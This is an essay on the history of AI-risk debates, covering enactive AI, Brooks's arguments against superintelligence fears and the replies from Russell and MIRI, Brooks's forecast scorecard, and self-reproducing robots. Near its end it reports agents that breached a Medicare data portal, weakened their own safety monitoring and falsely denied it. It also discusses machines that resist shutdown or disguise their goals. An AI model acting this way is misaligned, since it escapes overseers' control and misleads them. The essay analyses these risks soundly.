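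The other article, *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014), compared worrying about superintelligence with worrying about the misuse of faster-than-light travel. Winfield argued that someone who heard enough nightmare scenarios about such travel might want to ban research on it and forget about climate change. His point about attention was fair, and he named climate change and bioterrorism as neglected risks. But the comparison has become less convincing. Known physics gives no reason to expect faster-than-light travel, whereas human brains were already proof that general intelligence is physically possible, and AI has since become far more capable.

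Winfield's confidence about switching machines off also fits poorly with his research on swarms. He and Nembrini had warned in 2005 that a swarm might be hard to control if it began to behave unexpectedly. They saw it as a strength that swarms have no chain of command that a single fault could disable, but this also means an operator can't use one to stop a swarm.

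## 2003 to 2023: whether a machine needs a body or a life to have goals

One of Winfield's five conditions allowed for a machine that harmed people out of malice. Some artificial life researchers thought that no existing kind of machine could feel malice or want anything, because it has nothing to lose. In their view, only a system that must keep itself going has goals of its own.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, then at the University of Sussex, made this argument in "Organismically-Inspired Robotics" (2003). He accepted that robots like Brooks's, which sense and act in a continuous loop, were an advance, but he thought that saying such a robot cares about what it does was only a figure of speech. Froese and Ziemke built a research programme on the idea in "Enactive artificial intelligence" (2009). They offered it as an answer to Brooks's suspicion that everyone had missed an organising principle of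 living things, which he later called "the juice".

The word "enactive" comes from *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, who held that a living thing creates a meaningful world for itself by acting. They counted Brooks's robots as enactive AI. By 2009 Froese and Ziemke thought many researchers would no longer agree.

### Thermostats, torpedoes and cells

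A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the goal belongs to the person who set it. Froese and Ziemke thought the same of a robot with internal signals for hunger and thirst, since those labels mean something only to the engineers. They took this distinction from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared a target-seeking torpedo with an organism. The torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, whereas an organism has to keep working to exist, and it can fail. By this standard, Walter's robot tortoise Elsie never needed its charger, because it remained the same tortoise when its batteries were flat.

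The argument uses four technical terms:

- **Autopoiesis** is the continuous production by a system of the components that make it up. A cell's metabolism builds its membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals of the metabolism from drifting apart.
- **Constitutive autonomy** is the same circular organisation in any medium. The processes in a network depend on one another to continue, and together they form a distinct whole that would otherwise fall apart.
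- **Adaptivity** is a system's ability to detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and to turn back.
- **Sense-making** is treating events as better or worse for one's own continuation.

Froese and Ziemke held that sense-making requires constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. With constitutive autonomy alone, everything that doesn't destroy the system is equally good for it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs adaptivity as well, because it has to register that more sugar is better than less.

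It isn't obvious why a fragile existence should produce caring. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and can go out, but nobody thinks it cares whether it does. Requiring adaptivity presumably excludes the flame, but Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that a precarious existence does not logically entail a meaningful point of view. They ask readers to judge the inference by the coherence of the whole theory. Coherence may be enough to support a theory of the mind, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a machine is safe.

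### A robot with its sensors swapped

People eventually adapt to goggles that distort their vision, even though humans did not evolve to cope with them. Di Paolo wanted to know whether a robot could also recover from disruptions it had not been prepared for. He drew on W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, who had proposed that when an organism's vital quantities leave their safe range, its internal connections change until the quantities return.

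The experiment used simulated robots and went as follows:

1. Di Paolo evolved robots to approach a series of lights and to keep the firing rate of each artificial neuron within a set range.
2. Whenever a neuron's rate left that range, a rule changed the strength of its incoming connections.
3. He then swapped the left and right light sensors of the evolved robots.
4. The robots turned away from the lights, which pushed neurons out of range, and the connections began to change. In some robots, the neurons settled down only once the robot was approaching lights again.

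Suppose a robot with one connection turns left by w × (left sensor − right sensor). With a light on its left, readings of 6 and 4, and w = 1, it turns left by 2, towards the light. Swapping the sensors makes the result −2, so the robot turns away from the light unless w changes to −1. Di Paolo's repair rule changed connections until the firing rates were acceptable. The rule did not refer to lights, but evolution had happened to link acceptable rates with approaching the light. Some robots also recovered from other disruptions that they had never met while evolving.

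Froese and Ziemke pointed out that this link could fail, because a robot's neurons might return to their firing range while it still avoided the light. The robot would meet its internal standard but be useless, which is a form of specification gaming where the score is inside the robot. They thought engineers could reduce this problem but never remove it, because the experimenter had chosen the firing range, so by their own standard even this robot had no goals.

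Nobody had yet built a system that met both of their requirements. One of the closest was a simulated cell by Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki, which continually repaired its own membrane. The membrane broke and healed more often on the side facing away from the raw material, so the cell crept towards a richer supply without any separate sensors or motors. Researchers disagreed about whether a simulation like this could be autonomous or only model an autonomous system.

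### A chess program guards its king

If the enactive argument is right, present software has no will, so it cannot want to dominate anyone. Froese and Ziemke supplied the premise when they wrote that current AI systems "have nothing to be concerned about", but they were discussing how to model living minds and drew no conclusion about safety. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, came closer to drawing one. He argued that an AI that does not produce and maintain itself has only its programmers' priorities.

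A chess program also has nothing at stake, and its designers chose its aim, as with the thermostat. Suppose it scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If capturing a rook would let its opponent force checkmate, the capture is worth 0. If moving its king to safety would secure a draw, that move is worth 0.5, so the program moves the king. It defends its king even though it doesn't care about chess, and an opponent who expected otherwise would soon lose.

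Instrumental convergence requires only that a machine's behaviour be organised around an objective, not that the machine care about it in any stronger sense. In *Domination*, Matthew Butterick summarises Bostrom's example of an AI that consumes the planet to make paperclips, and stresses that the risk does not depend on the machine developing a will of its own. An enactive theorist could say that the paperclips were the makers' goal and never the machine's, but the harm would be the same.

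Another reason the chess program is harmless is that it deals only with the board. It defends its king, but it will do nothing to stop an operator from closing it one move before it wins. This narrow scope protects people, and they lose that protection as developers give programs more knowledge and more ways to act, whether or not the programs have needs.

The enactive side has a better reply, which is that software with nothing at stake could never become capable enough to threaten people. Froese and Ziemke argued that a system with no needs has no standpoint from which to tell what matters in an unfamiliar situation. The reply would hold only if this always made such systems brittle, and Froese and Ziemke also allowed that the lack of real agency might not matter for engineering. Large language models have since learned to handle many kinds of unfamiliar tasks without bodies or needs. The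 enactive account has therefore been a poor guide to what machines can do, though it may still be right about what it takes for something to matter to a machine.

It is also uncertain how much software the account excludes. Varela's definition of autonomy covers nervous systems, immune systems and even social systems. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama ground goals in the way an organism's patterns of sensing and acting maintain themselves. A habit can sustain itself this way, since practising it makes it more likely to recur. If self-sustaining habits are enough for goals, a machine might have goals without a metabolism.

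### Machines with real needs

Froese and Ziemke wanted researchers to create systems that have something at stake. They argued that an engineer couldn't design one directly, because that would impose the engineer's goals, and that an evolutionary algorithm would also impose those goals through its fitness function. The engineer would have to set up conditions in which an agent formed itself, and would have "no direct influence at all" on the result. They called this the hard problem of enactive AI and treated it as a problem of method.

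They expected such a system to be unusually robust, because it would maintain its entire organisation, including its own maintenance mechanisms. But it would also counteract an operator's attempts to change or stop it, as it would any other disturbance. They did not raise this problem, and their conclusion lists practical, scientific, philosophical and ethical benefits but no hazards.

An ordinary robot may not start a job if its battery is below 20 per cent, but an engineer can change that threshold to 5 per cent. The limits of a system that has to keep itself going would depend on how it was organised, and nobody could change them by editing a setting. People could offer it energy in return for work, as they do with animals, but this would work only as long as it couldn't get energy elsewhere.

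Others did describe the danger. Alexander Riegler argued in *The paradox of autonomy* (2008) that household robots need more autonomy to cope with unpredictable people but become harder to instruct as they gain it, partly because engineers judge a robot by what it does, while an autonomous system acts to control what it senses. Bruiger called the trade-off between autonomy and control unavoidable, and thought programmers could pass their values to a truly autonomous machine only as imperfectly as parents pass theirs to children.

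The philosopher Matthew Sims (not Karl Sims, who evolved walking creatures) both proposed such machines and warned about them. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) defined self-concern as a system's tendency to return to states that let it keep maintaining itself. Sims took up Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's question of whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders until it destroys itself. Tilden's mine-clearing robots were meant to behave in almost exactly this way.

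Sims thought self-concern had three necessary conditions. A system must control its exchange of energy with its surroundings, the parts of its body in contact with the world must also carry information about its internal state, and its smaller and larger parts must to some extent survive or fail together. One of his suggestions was a robot powered by electricity from bacteria. If the robot sought out places where its bacteria could feed, the robot and the bacteria would keep each other going, and the bacteria's concern for themselves might become the source of concern in the whole system.

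Froese and Ziemke had already considered a robot of this kind, EcoBot-II, which was built by Chris Melhuish's group in Bristol and used microbes to turn unrefined organic matter into electricity. They thought the need for food belonged to the microbes and that the designers had imposed it on the robot. But if the robot could forage well enough to feed the microbes, the cycle of foraging and feeding might count as a self-maintaining system, though the robot by itself would not.

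At the end of his paper, Matthew Sims warned that a self-concerned machine might disguise its immediate goals in order to survive, as some animals feign death, and that it might compete with people for resources. He asked how designers could prevent this without defeating the purpose of giving it self-concern, and left the question open. He also asked whether people would be obliged not to thwart such a machine, which Bryson would advise against building.

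The enactive programme would therefore create the hazard that its theory says present machines lack. This danger seems distant, since the programme's most advanced product in 2009 was a simulated cell that drifted towards food. A developer could produce a similar hazard much sooner by telling a capable software agent to keep itself running and earn the money for its own computing. Froese and Ziemke would deny that this instruction gave the agent a real need, but the agent would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, just as the chess program has a reason to protect its king.

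### Chapman, Agre and power without a mind

David Chapman and Philip Agre worked at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, alongside Brooks. Chapman had proved that planning by general-purpose reasoning is intractable, and they looked for another way to explain everyday activity. In 1987 they presented Pengi, a program that played Pengo, a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at killer bees.

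Pengi picked things out by their current role, such as the bee chasing the penguin or the block the penguin could kick, whereas a conventional planner would have named every bee and block and tracked where each one was. Its rules linked these roles to actions, and it chose again from moment to moment. When one bee died and another took up the chase, the same rules applied to the new bee. Pengi played badly, but it could get behind a block, kick it at a bee, and run away when a bee came after it, even though it stored no plan to survive and had nothing to lose.

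Agre and Chapman both later left this kind of research. Agre studied the social effects of computing, and argued in "Surveillance and Capture" (1994) that organisations restructure people's activities so that computers can track them. Chapman argued in *Better without AI* (2023) that AI could be catastrophic without resembling a mind. He thought the danger came from the power AI systems gain, and that debates about whether machines will have minds or wills distract from it.

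According to Chapman, AI systems that people can't understand already make major social and cultural decisions. He feared this would destroy people's ability to make sense of the world, and so to act in it. People might become helpless, or revolt against the machines and wreck systems they depend on to live.

Recommendation software, one of his main examples, shows how power can build up without a plan. A program selects posts that keep people reading, some writers learn which posts it selects and write more like them, and the company earns more and gives the program a larger audience. The company has an interest in this growth even though the program has none, so it is not very reassuring that software has no needs when it serves an organisation that does.

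Chapman's remedies include ending digital surveillance and making computers harder to break into, which would limit the power available to any AI, however it worked internally. His account is less convincing where it separates power from intelligence, because people and companies usually hand power to a system when it does something well. Researchers also disagree about how far recommendation software has changed people's politics.

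Chapman and Brooks both learned from their early work that a system's behaviour can look purposeful when it has no purpose stored inside it. Brooks, who holds that AI systems lack intent, takes this as a reason to discount stories about machines that decide to take over. Chapman concludes instead that lack of intent doesn't make a system safe, because a system can be effective without intent. Chapman has the stronger argument here, since the chess program is hard to beat even though it has no intent.

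Their later experience probably matters too. Brooks went on to build and sell physical robots, which gain abilities slowly and fail in front of their owners. Chapman was writing about software that already reached billions of people, who may not notice how it affects them. Brooks was also answering people who feared a robot takeover, while Chapman feared that people would lose control of events while still nominally in charge. Brooks expected people to add controls when robots behaved in ways they disliked. If Chapman is right, people may not understand the software's behaviour well enough to know that it needs controls.

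## 2014 to 2026: Rodney Brooks against the superintelligence argument

Around the time of *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks expected people to fit robots with controls long before any robot could take over. He returned to the subject in November 2014 with an essay for the website of his company Rethink Robotics, which also appeared on Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* a few months earlier, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning the public about AI. Brooks told everyone to relax. He complained that many of those raising the alarm worked in technology but not in AI, and misunderstood both its recent progress and how much remained to be done. Winfield published similar reassurances in the newspapers that year.

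Brooks's argument has six steps:

1. A machine that was evil towards people would need an intention to do something, and an understanding of human goals, motives and behaviour.
2. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, supplies neither. A trained network can pick out pictures of cats, but it doesn't know what a cat is, can't explain how it recognised one, and wants nothing.
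3. Faster computers will not fill this gap, because the missing part is scientific understanding.
4. The machine would also need a direct understanding of the physical world, and dexterous hands or other tools that could outdo people's.
5. Each of these is harder than problems that have already taken engineers a century, so they will most likely take centuries.
6. Worrying about malevolent AI now is therefore a waste of time.

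Brooks supported step 3 with an example from flight. People had built winged aircraft for over a hundred years, but only recently had Russ Tedrake and others at MIT made one land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Faster computers helped, but Brooks thought the main advance was working out the mathematics of a stalling wing. The example shows that computing power may not be enough, but not how long the missing science will take in another field.

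His main evidence about machines was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner from iRobot, which he had co-founded. He thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot, since most others either repeated one task or had an operator deciding their next action. A Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that has moved, and can detect a stair in three separate ways before it falls. When its sound sensor picks up dirt rattling through the suction system, it circles the spot until the rattling drops below a set level. But it doesn't know that people or houses exist, or that the people have anything to do with the dirt.

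This is good evidence about robots in 2014 but much weaker evidence about danger. A Roomba treats a person like any other obstacle, which is harmless because it is small and light. A forklift truck that did not distinguish people from boxes would be dangerous for that reason. Brooks also said that the Roomba had no idea its real mission was to clean people's houses. It responds to rattling, which its designers chose as a sign of dirt. The third step of the superintelligence argument is about this difference between what people want and what a machine acts on, yet Brooks offered an example of it as a reason not to worry.

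### Playing chess without knowing it

In 2015 the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), Brooks argued that the alarm came from people inferring a machine's competence from its performance, as they do with each other. When a person does something well, others can safely assume a good deal about what else that person can do. Somebody who plays excellent chess can usually explain why one type of move is better than another, and teach the game. A chess program that beats every human can do neither, and doesn't know that it is playing a game.

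His other example was software that could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The software could locate the baby only roughly and might have labelled a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby. It was no use to a robot that had to guide a bottle to the baby's mouth. Brooks compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing better car engines and concluding that warp drives would arrive soon.

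The distinction is useful, and people who read too much into a test score still make the mistake he described. But a machine's performance may be what matters to someone facing it. The chess example is also hard to reconcile with his claim about computing power. Brooks explained that by the 1970s, fast computers searching through huge numbers of moves had overtaken programs that imitated how people said they thought. More computing did produce superhuman results in chess, without anyone having to discover how humans understand the game.

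Researchers were trying to add a form of attention to deep learning, and Brooks wrote that nobody knew how long this would take or whether the whole approach would reach a dead end. He pointed out that many researchers had been wrongly sure that backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, had no future. In 2017 a group at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", the paper behind today's large language models.

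### Harm without malice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian group that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied to Brooks in 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. MIRI agreed with him about the limits of current AI and of faster hardware, and added that nobody was worried about "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots". It objected that Brooks had answered a film plot in which a machine becomes so human that it grows proud or resentful and rebels. Bostrom had described a machine that keeps getting better at predicting and planning, and that treats people as resources or competition because nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

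MIRI illustrated the difference with the chess computer Deep Blue. If Deep Blue controlled a robotic knight that might crush someone trapped on a giant chessboard, that person would want to know how well Deep Blue plays, not whether it really intends anything.

Brooks was in a weak position to object, because in 1991 he had allowed observers to speak of a robot's goals. By 2014 he required something more before he would say a machine had intent, and in a later video that The Robot Report quoted, he said that AI systems lacked the intentionality "even of an insect". These views are consistent if he means more by intent than having goals, but then a machine without intent in his sense could still have goals, pursue them well and do damage.

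MIRI cited Knight Capital, an American trading firm, as a real case of harm without malice. In 2012 faulty code in the firm's trading software made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and cost it $440 million. The software wasn't clever and people stopped it, so the case supports only the point that a program can do serious damage by efficiently doing the wrong thing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had explained why a much more capable program might do worse. His reply to Brooks and others, *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), came out three days after Robohub published the essay. In the passage MIRI quotes, Russell argues that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes, and one of those may be something people care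 about.

For example, suppose a machine divides 100 litres of water a minute between a bottling plant and a village, and its score is the number of litres that reach the plant. The best plan sends all 100 litres to the plant and none to the village. If the designers notice the omission and make each litre worth 0.9 points at the village and 1 point at the plant, the best plan stays the same, because every litre still scores more at the plant. Neither plan depends on the machine having any opinion about the villagers. To change the result, the designers would have to give the village's first litres a much higher value or set a minimum, and they would have to do something similar for everything else that matters.

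Brooks also argued that human-level AI was centuries away. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when it would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and suspiciously many of them had put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing. Sotala objected that Brooks had then made a confident guess of his own, and that if nobody knows, human-level AI might come soon or late.

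Russell took his title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning against assuming that something is far off because an expert doesn't know how to do it. But one well-chosen story can't show that AI was close, and even after Szilard's idea the first bomb took twelve years and an enormous project.

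MIRI also denied that a distant date would settle the matter, since a 200-year wait for general AI would be little comfort if safe general AI was 250 years away. This seems right, although people who start work two centuries early may well study the wrong kind of machine. Bostrom gave more weight to late dates than the experts he surveyed did, so he was not relying on a short timetable.

### Would a clever machine know better?

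In 2017 Brooks published a list of seven deadly sins of AI predictions, one of which was confusing performance with competence. He also attacked the orthogonality thesis. He thought no program could be clever enough to find ways to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for the people who had set them.

Russell answered this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, he called Brooks's argument the most explicit critique of the thesis. Russell replied that Brooks is imagining a case where the best way to reach the machine's goals causes problems for people. He argued that those problems must involve things people value but left out of the goals, so the machine may know it is causing them and still have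 no reason to stop.

A delivery machine might be scored on the number of parcels it delivers in an hour. It can deliver ten by parking legally, or twelve by blocking an ambulance bay. Understanding what ambulances are for makes the second plan work better, because the machine can predict when an ambulance will arrive and when somebody will tow it away, and so block the bay for as long as possible. Russell compared the idea that intelligence brings good goals to expecting a self-driving car to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as its driving improves.

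A better version of Brooks's objection is that people usually give instructions in words rather than as a score, and expect the listener to know what they mean. A machine that understood people well enough to subvert their society would surely understand that "deliver the parcels quickly" doesn't include blocking ambulances. Language models largely support this, because they usually interpret requests sensibly. Russell's "inevitable" applies to a machine that pursues a fixed objective written by its makers, which is a poor description of how developers now train models.

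But a machine can know what people mean without acting on it, so it has to be trained separately to do so. Winfield and Vanderelst's button-guessing robot had used the same predictions both to help a person and to mislead her. Understanding human wishes is probably necessary for a machine to serve them reliably, but Brooks's argument holds only if it is also sufficient.

### A panel in Brussels

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London who works on evolutionary computation, went further than Brooks. In October 2017 the European Parliament's science and technology panel held a workshop on whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. According to the European Parliament (2017), Bentley told the workshop that AI was good at specific tasks but would never have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity. The following March he and three other speakers contributed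 opinion pieces to the Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

Bentley evolves programs, so he knows how much work it takes to get a good solution to even one narrow problem, and he was understandably unimpressed by talk of superintelligence. His "never" is much harder to defend, because natural evolution, which his field imitates, did produce general intelligence. John Holland and John Koza, who pioneered that field, had doubted in 2000 only that machines would get there soon. Russell, replying to other researchers who had called superhuman robots probably impossible, asked what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain.

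Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, took the opposite side. According to the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge, he granted that human extinction was unlikely but held that people must consider it seriously because so much is at stake. For example, a one in a thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have lived later.

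That reasoning can justify almost anything if the probability is invented, so it needs some evidence that the danger is real and that work on it would help. But it does show that Bentley had to be practically certain to dismiss the risk altogether, and Häggström needed only to show that nobody was entitled to such certainty. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the same panel, suggested that governments treat the two time horizons separately, since a superhuman intelligence by 2070 was much less certain than a jump in unemployment around 2030.

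### Brooks marks his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that he had done pretty well but had been slightly too optimistic, although many readers in 2018 had thought him a pessimist.

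The table gives some of his forecasts about AI and robots, with their position in the second half of 2026.

| Forecast from 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The next big thing after deep learning emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Held: large language models, in 2023 |
| People can buy a conversational agent with long-term context by 2025 | Missed, in Brooks's judgement |
| Driverless taxis pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city, no earlier than 2032 | Disputed: Waymo offered something close by 2024 |
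| Driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Almost certain to hold |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available between 2030 and 2040 | Open, with slow progress |
| A robot gives old people physical help with several tasks, no earlier than 2028 | Brooks has already counted it as correct |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030 | Open |

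For most of these forecasts, Brooks gave only a "no earlier than" date, which makes them easier to get right because they hold even if the technology arrives late or never. The smaller number for which he also gave a deadline are a better test, and his misses among those tend to be too optimistic. For example, he expected weekly suborbital tourist flights by 2026, and these have not happened. In 2018 he also correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would build on papers already published, but he admits he had no idea that it would be language models.

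The taxi forecast is the hardest to judge. By the end of 2024, Waymo, Google's self-driving company, was running a service in San Francisco that Brooks said looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. He doesn't count it, because people help the cars. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, lists three groups of helpers: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a car what to do when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers who go out to close doors that passengers have left open.

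Brooks's argument has some support. Executives in 2017 were promising cars that needed no human help, and by his count all 18 of their predictions that had fallen due by the end of 2025 had failed. The cars' reliance on staff also matters in practice. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. In 1989 Brooks and Flynn had expected large numbers of robots to make a mission reliable, but many of Waymo's cars got stuck at once because they all depended on the same few people.

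Still, a passenger can cross the city in a car with nobody at the wheel, and few people in 2018 would have said that this meant driverless cars had not arrived. Brooks did better at predicting how widely the service would spread. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, even though he agreed to count taxis with remote helpers for this forecast.

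Brooks's forecasts about robot hands have held up best. The improvement since 2018 has been in suction grippers, which now pick objects out of jumbled piles much better than any hand with fingers. A suction cup bends to fit what it touches, so once the software has chosen a spot from a camera image, the vacuum does nearly all the rest. Fingers have to keep adjusting to forces that a camera can't detect. Brooks thinks companies that train robot hands from video are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks their methods reduce robots to "apps with legs and arms" by cancelling out the body's weight and inertia.

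This is his old distinction between being situated and being embodied, and it explains the slow progress better than most of the companies have. Independent observers also consider the problem unsolved. In November 2026 Robohub reported that AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford, had named embodied AI as one of its open grand challenges.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (1 August 2026), Brooks drew a general lesson from his record. He argues that people go wrong when they see how fast hype spreads and expect everything else to keep up. Hype about a new research idea can spread within months, but according to Brooks the idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory technology. Wide adoption then takes twenty years or more, even for software, and a technology needs over fifty years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.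 Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, was known to every computer science graduate student within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

When a reader asked whether generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks told him he was making the "this time is different" mistake, and compared him to people who want to be alive when Jesus returns. History gives good reason to doubt that any technology will transform the economy in two or three years. But treating the question as a sign of wishful thinking leaves no way for evidence to count against the rule. The rule is also about how long it takes everybody to adopt a technology, and a system can be dangerous without everybody adopting it.

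### Software with no hands

By late 2026, the weakest part of Brooks's 2014 essay was its account of what learning systems would be unable to do. He had written that deep learning did not help a machine explain how it knew something or work out what followed from it. A mathematical proof does both, and in November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of this software has a body or any manual skill.

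Brooks was right that faster computers would not be enough, since the new systems also needed a new network design and new training methods. But researchers found these within about a decade, without first solving the problem of connecting words to a robot's experience of the world, which he had treated as a central obstacle.

In January 2026 Brooks still described a language model as a machine for producing something that sounds like an answer. He recalled that ChatGPT had once given him detailed instructions for using nonexistent functions in Apple's software. But he saw real progress in coding assistants and credited it to boxing in, meaning extra mechanisms that limit or check what a model can say and do. In 2025 he had predicted that companies would need many such mechanisms over the next ten years and would compete mainly on them.

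That prediction looks good so far, although people have had to contain more from the agents than invented functions. "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

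On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News (October 2026), in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", reported that the company thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

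Each of these cases can be explained by an agent that keeps trying to finish its task and treats a barrier as one more thing to get past. The agents caused trouble without any wish to harm people, so the first step of Brooks's argument fails as a guide to safety. The cases also fit Chapman's view that AI can be dangerous without resembling a mind. They are much weaker evidence for the last step of the superintelligence argument, because the known damage was small, the company found out what had happened, and no agent prevented people from stopping it.

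Brooks could fairly reply that he was writing about evil machines and that these are faulty tools. But his recent writing is also full of machines that are dangerous without being evil. He warns people to keep away from walking humanoid robots because they can fall on someone. Pressing the emergency stop may itself cause a fall, because it cuts the power to a robot that is balancing. In November 2025 he stood in front of a Waymo on the steep street outside his house and made it back away. The car had not detected a man unloading a lorry and tried three times to squeeze past.

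His requirement for dexterous hands looks less important too. The Medicare breach needed only a network connection, and software can get physical work done by paying people to do it. Waymo already offers gig workers about $20 to close a car door. Flynn and Brooks once planned for their candy-selling robot Seymour to get help in the same way. Hands would matter a great deal to a machine that tried to do without people, because it would have to maintain the power stations and build the chips itself. As long as robots are clumsy, such a machine would have the reason Butler described in 1863 to keep humans around.

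Brooks's current company, Robust AI, makes carts that move goods around warehouses. They have no remote operators, and anyone nearby can grab one and push it elsewhere. This is an excellent way to control a robot, and forty years of working on machines that a person in the same room could grab may explain some of his confidence. Nobody can grab an agent running in a data centre, so its operators depend on monitoring software to see what it is doing. In both of the cases OpenAI described on 20 October, its agents had weakened that software.

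## 2021 to 2026: the dispute over AI that reproduces and evolves

A robot that anyone can grab is easy to control as long as people decide how many robots there are. By 2021 Ágoston Eiben, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, was helping to develop robots that could reproduce in the physical world. He set out the dangers with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm.

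In such a system, each robot has a digital specification that serves as its DNA. A computer alters one robot's specification at random or mixes the specifications of two parents. 3D printers make the new body parts, and robot arms add ready-made processors, batteries and motors. Robots that work well have more offspring. Winfield was an engineer on a project that built a facility for this in Bristol. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues called the approach second-order engineering, because people design the process that designs the robots. They expected the first robots able to reproduce and evolve at least partly by themselves to appear within a decade.

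Eiben and colleagues described three risks from these robots, the first two of which did not require the robots to be clever. The first was multiplication, in which robots that reproduced unchecked could use up space, energy or materials, much as locusts ruin harvests by sheer numbers. The second was maladaptation, in which robots bred for a task might do it destructively, for instance by taking houses apart for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Evolved creatures in simulations had long found similarly unintended ways to score well, but they harmed no one because their world was simulated. The third was domination, in which robots that understand situations better than people begin to arrange people's lives for them, as parents do for children.

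They proposed three kinds of control and explained how evolution might undo each one.

| Control | What it would do | How evolution could undo it | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central reproduction facility with an off switch | Limit numbers and test new robots before release | Robots reproduce elsewhere, or become so lovable that nobody presses the switch | Control the supply of an essential ingredient |
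| Prediction | Show where evolution is heading | Robots stop sharing the data that the simulations need | A compulsory recorder, like an aircraft's black box |
| Built-in values | Stop robots from wanting to reproduce independently | Mutations change the values | Screen every new robot |

The central facility is the best of these safeguards because it works whatever the robots are like. A robot that needs a processor from the storeroom will not evolve a way to manufacture one, and Eiben and colleagues thought that kind of escape very unlikely. Prediction is much weaker because, as they admitted, nobody could yet model the evolution of real robots. Screening has the same weakness as Ofria's filter, which some digital organisms passed by behaving differently during the test.

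Robots could evolve to be lovable without intending to manipulate anyone. If keepers give a little more charging time to robots with big eyes or appealing sounds, those features will spread. Eiben and colleagues also gave keepers a moral reason not to switch the robots off. They suggested that people might come to see robots that reproduce and evolve as a form of life, and asked whether ending their evolution would then be more like killing than switching off a machine.

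Software needs no storeroom, because anyone with a suitable computer can copy it. The argument about evolving software therefore began with competition between companies.

### Hendrycks and the domesticated machine

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set off the dispute with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had stated in 1970:

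1. Individuals in a population differ.
2. The differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring inherit the differences.

Hendrycks argued that AI already meets all three conditions for natural selection. Many AI systems exist, people use and copy some more than others, and new systems keep features of old ones. Since natural selection usually favours selfish creatures, he expected it to favour selfish AI.

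*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI that helps engineers build a cleverer successor that they understand less well has behaved selfishly in this sense, whatever its motives. The process resembles the series of convenient purchases in Butler's letter of 1863.

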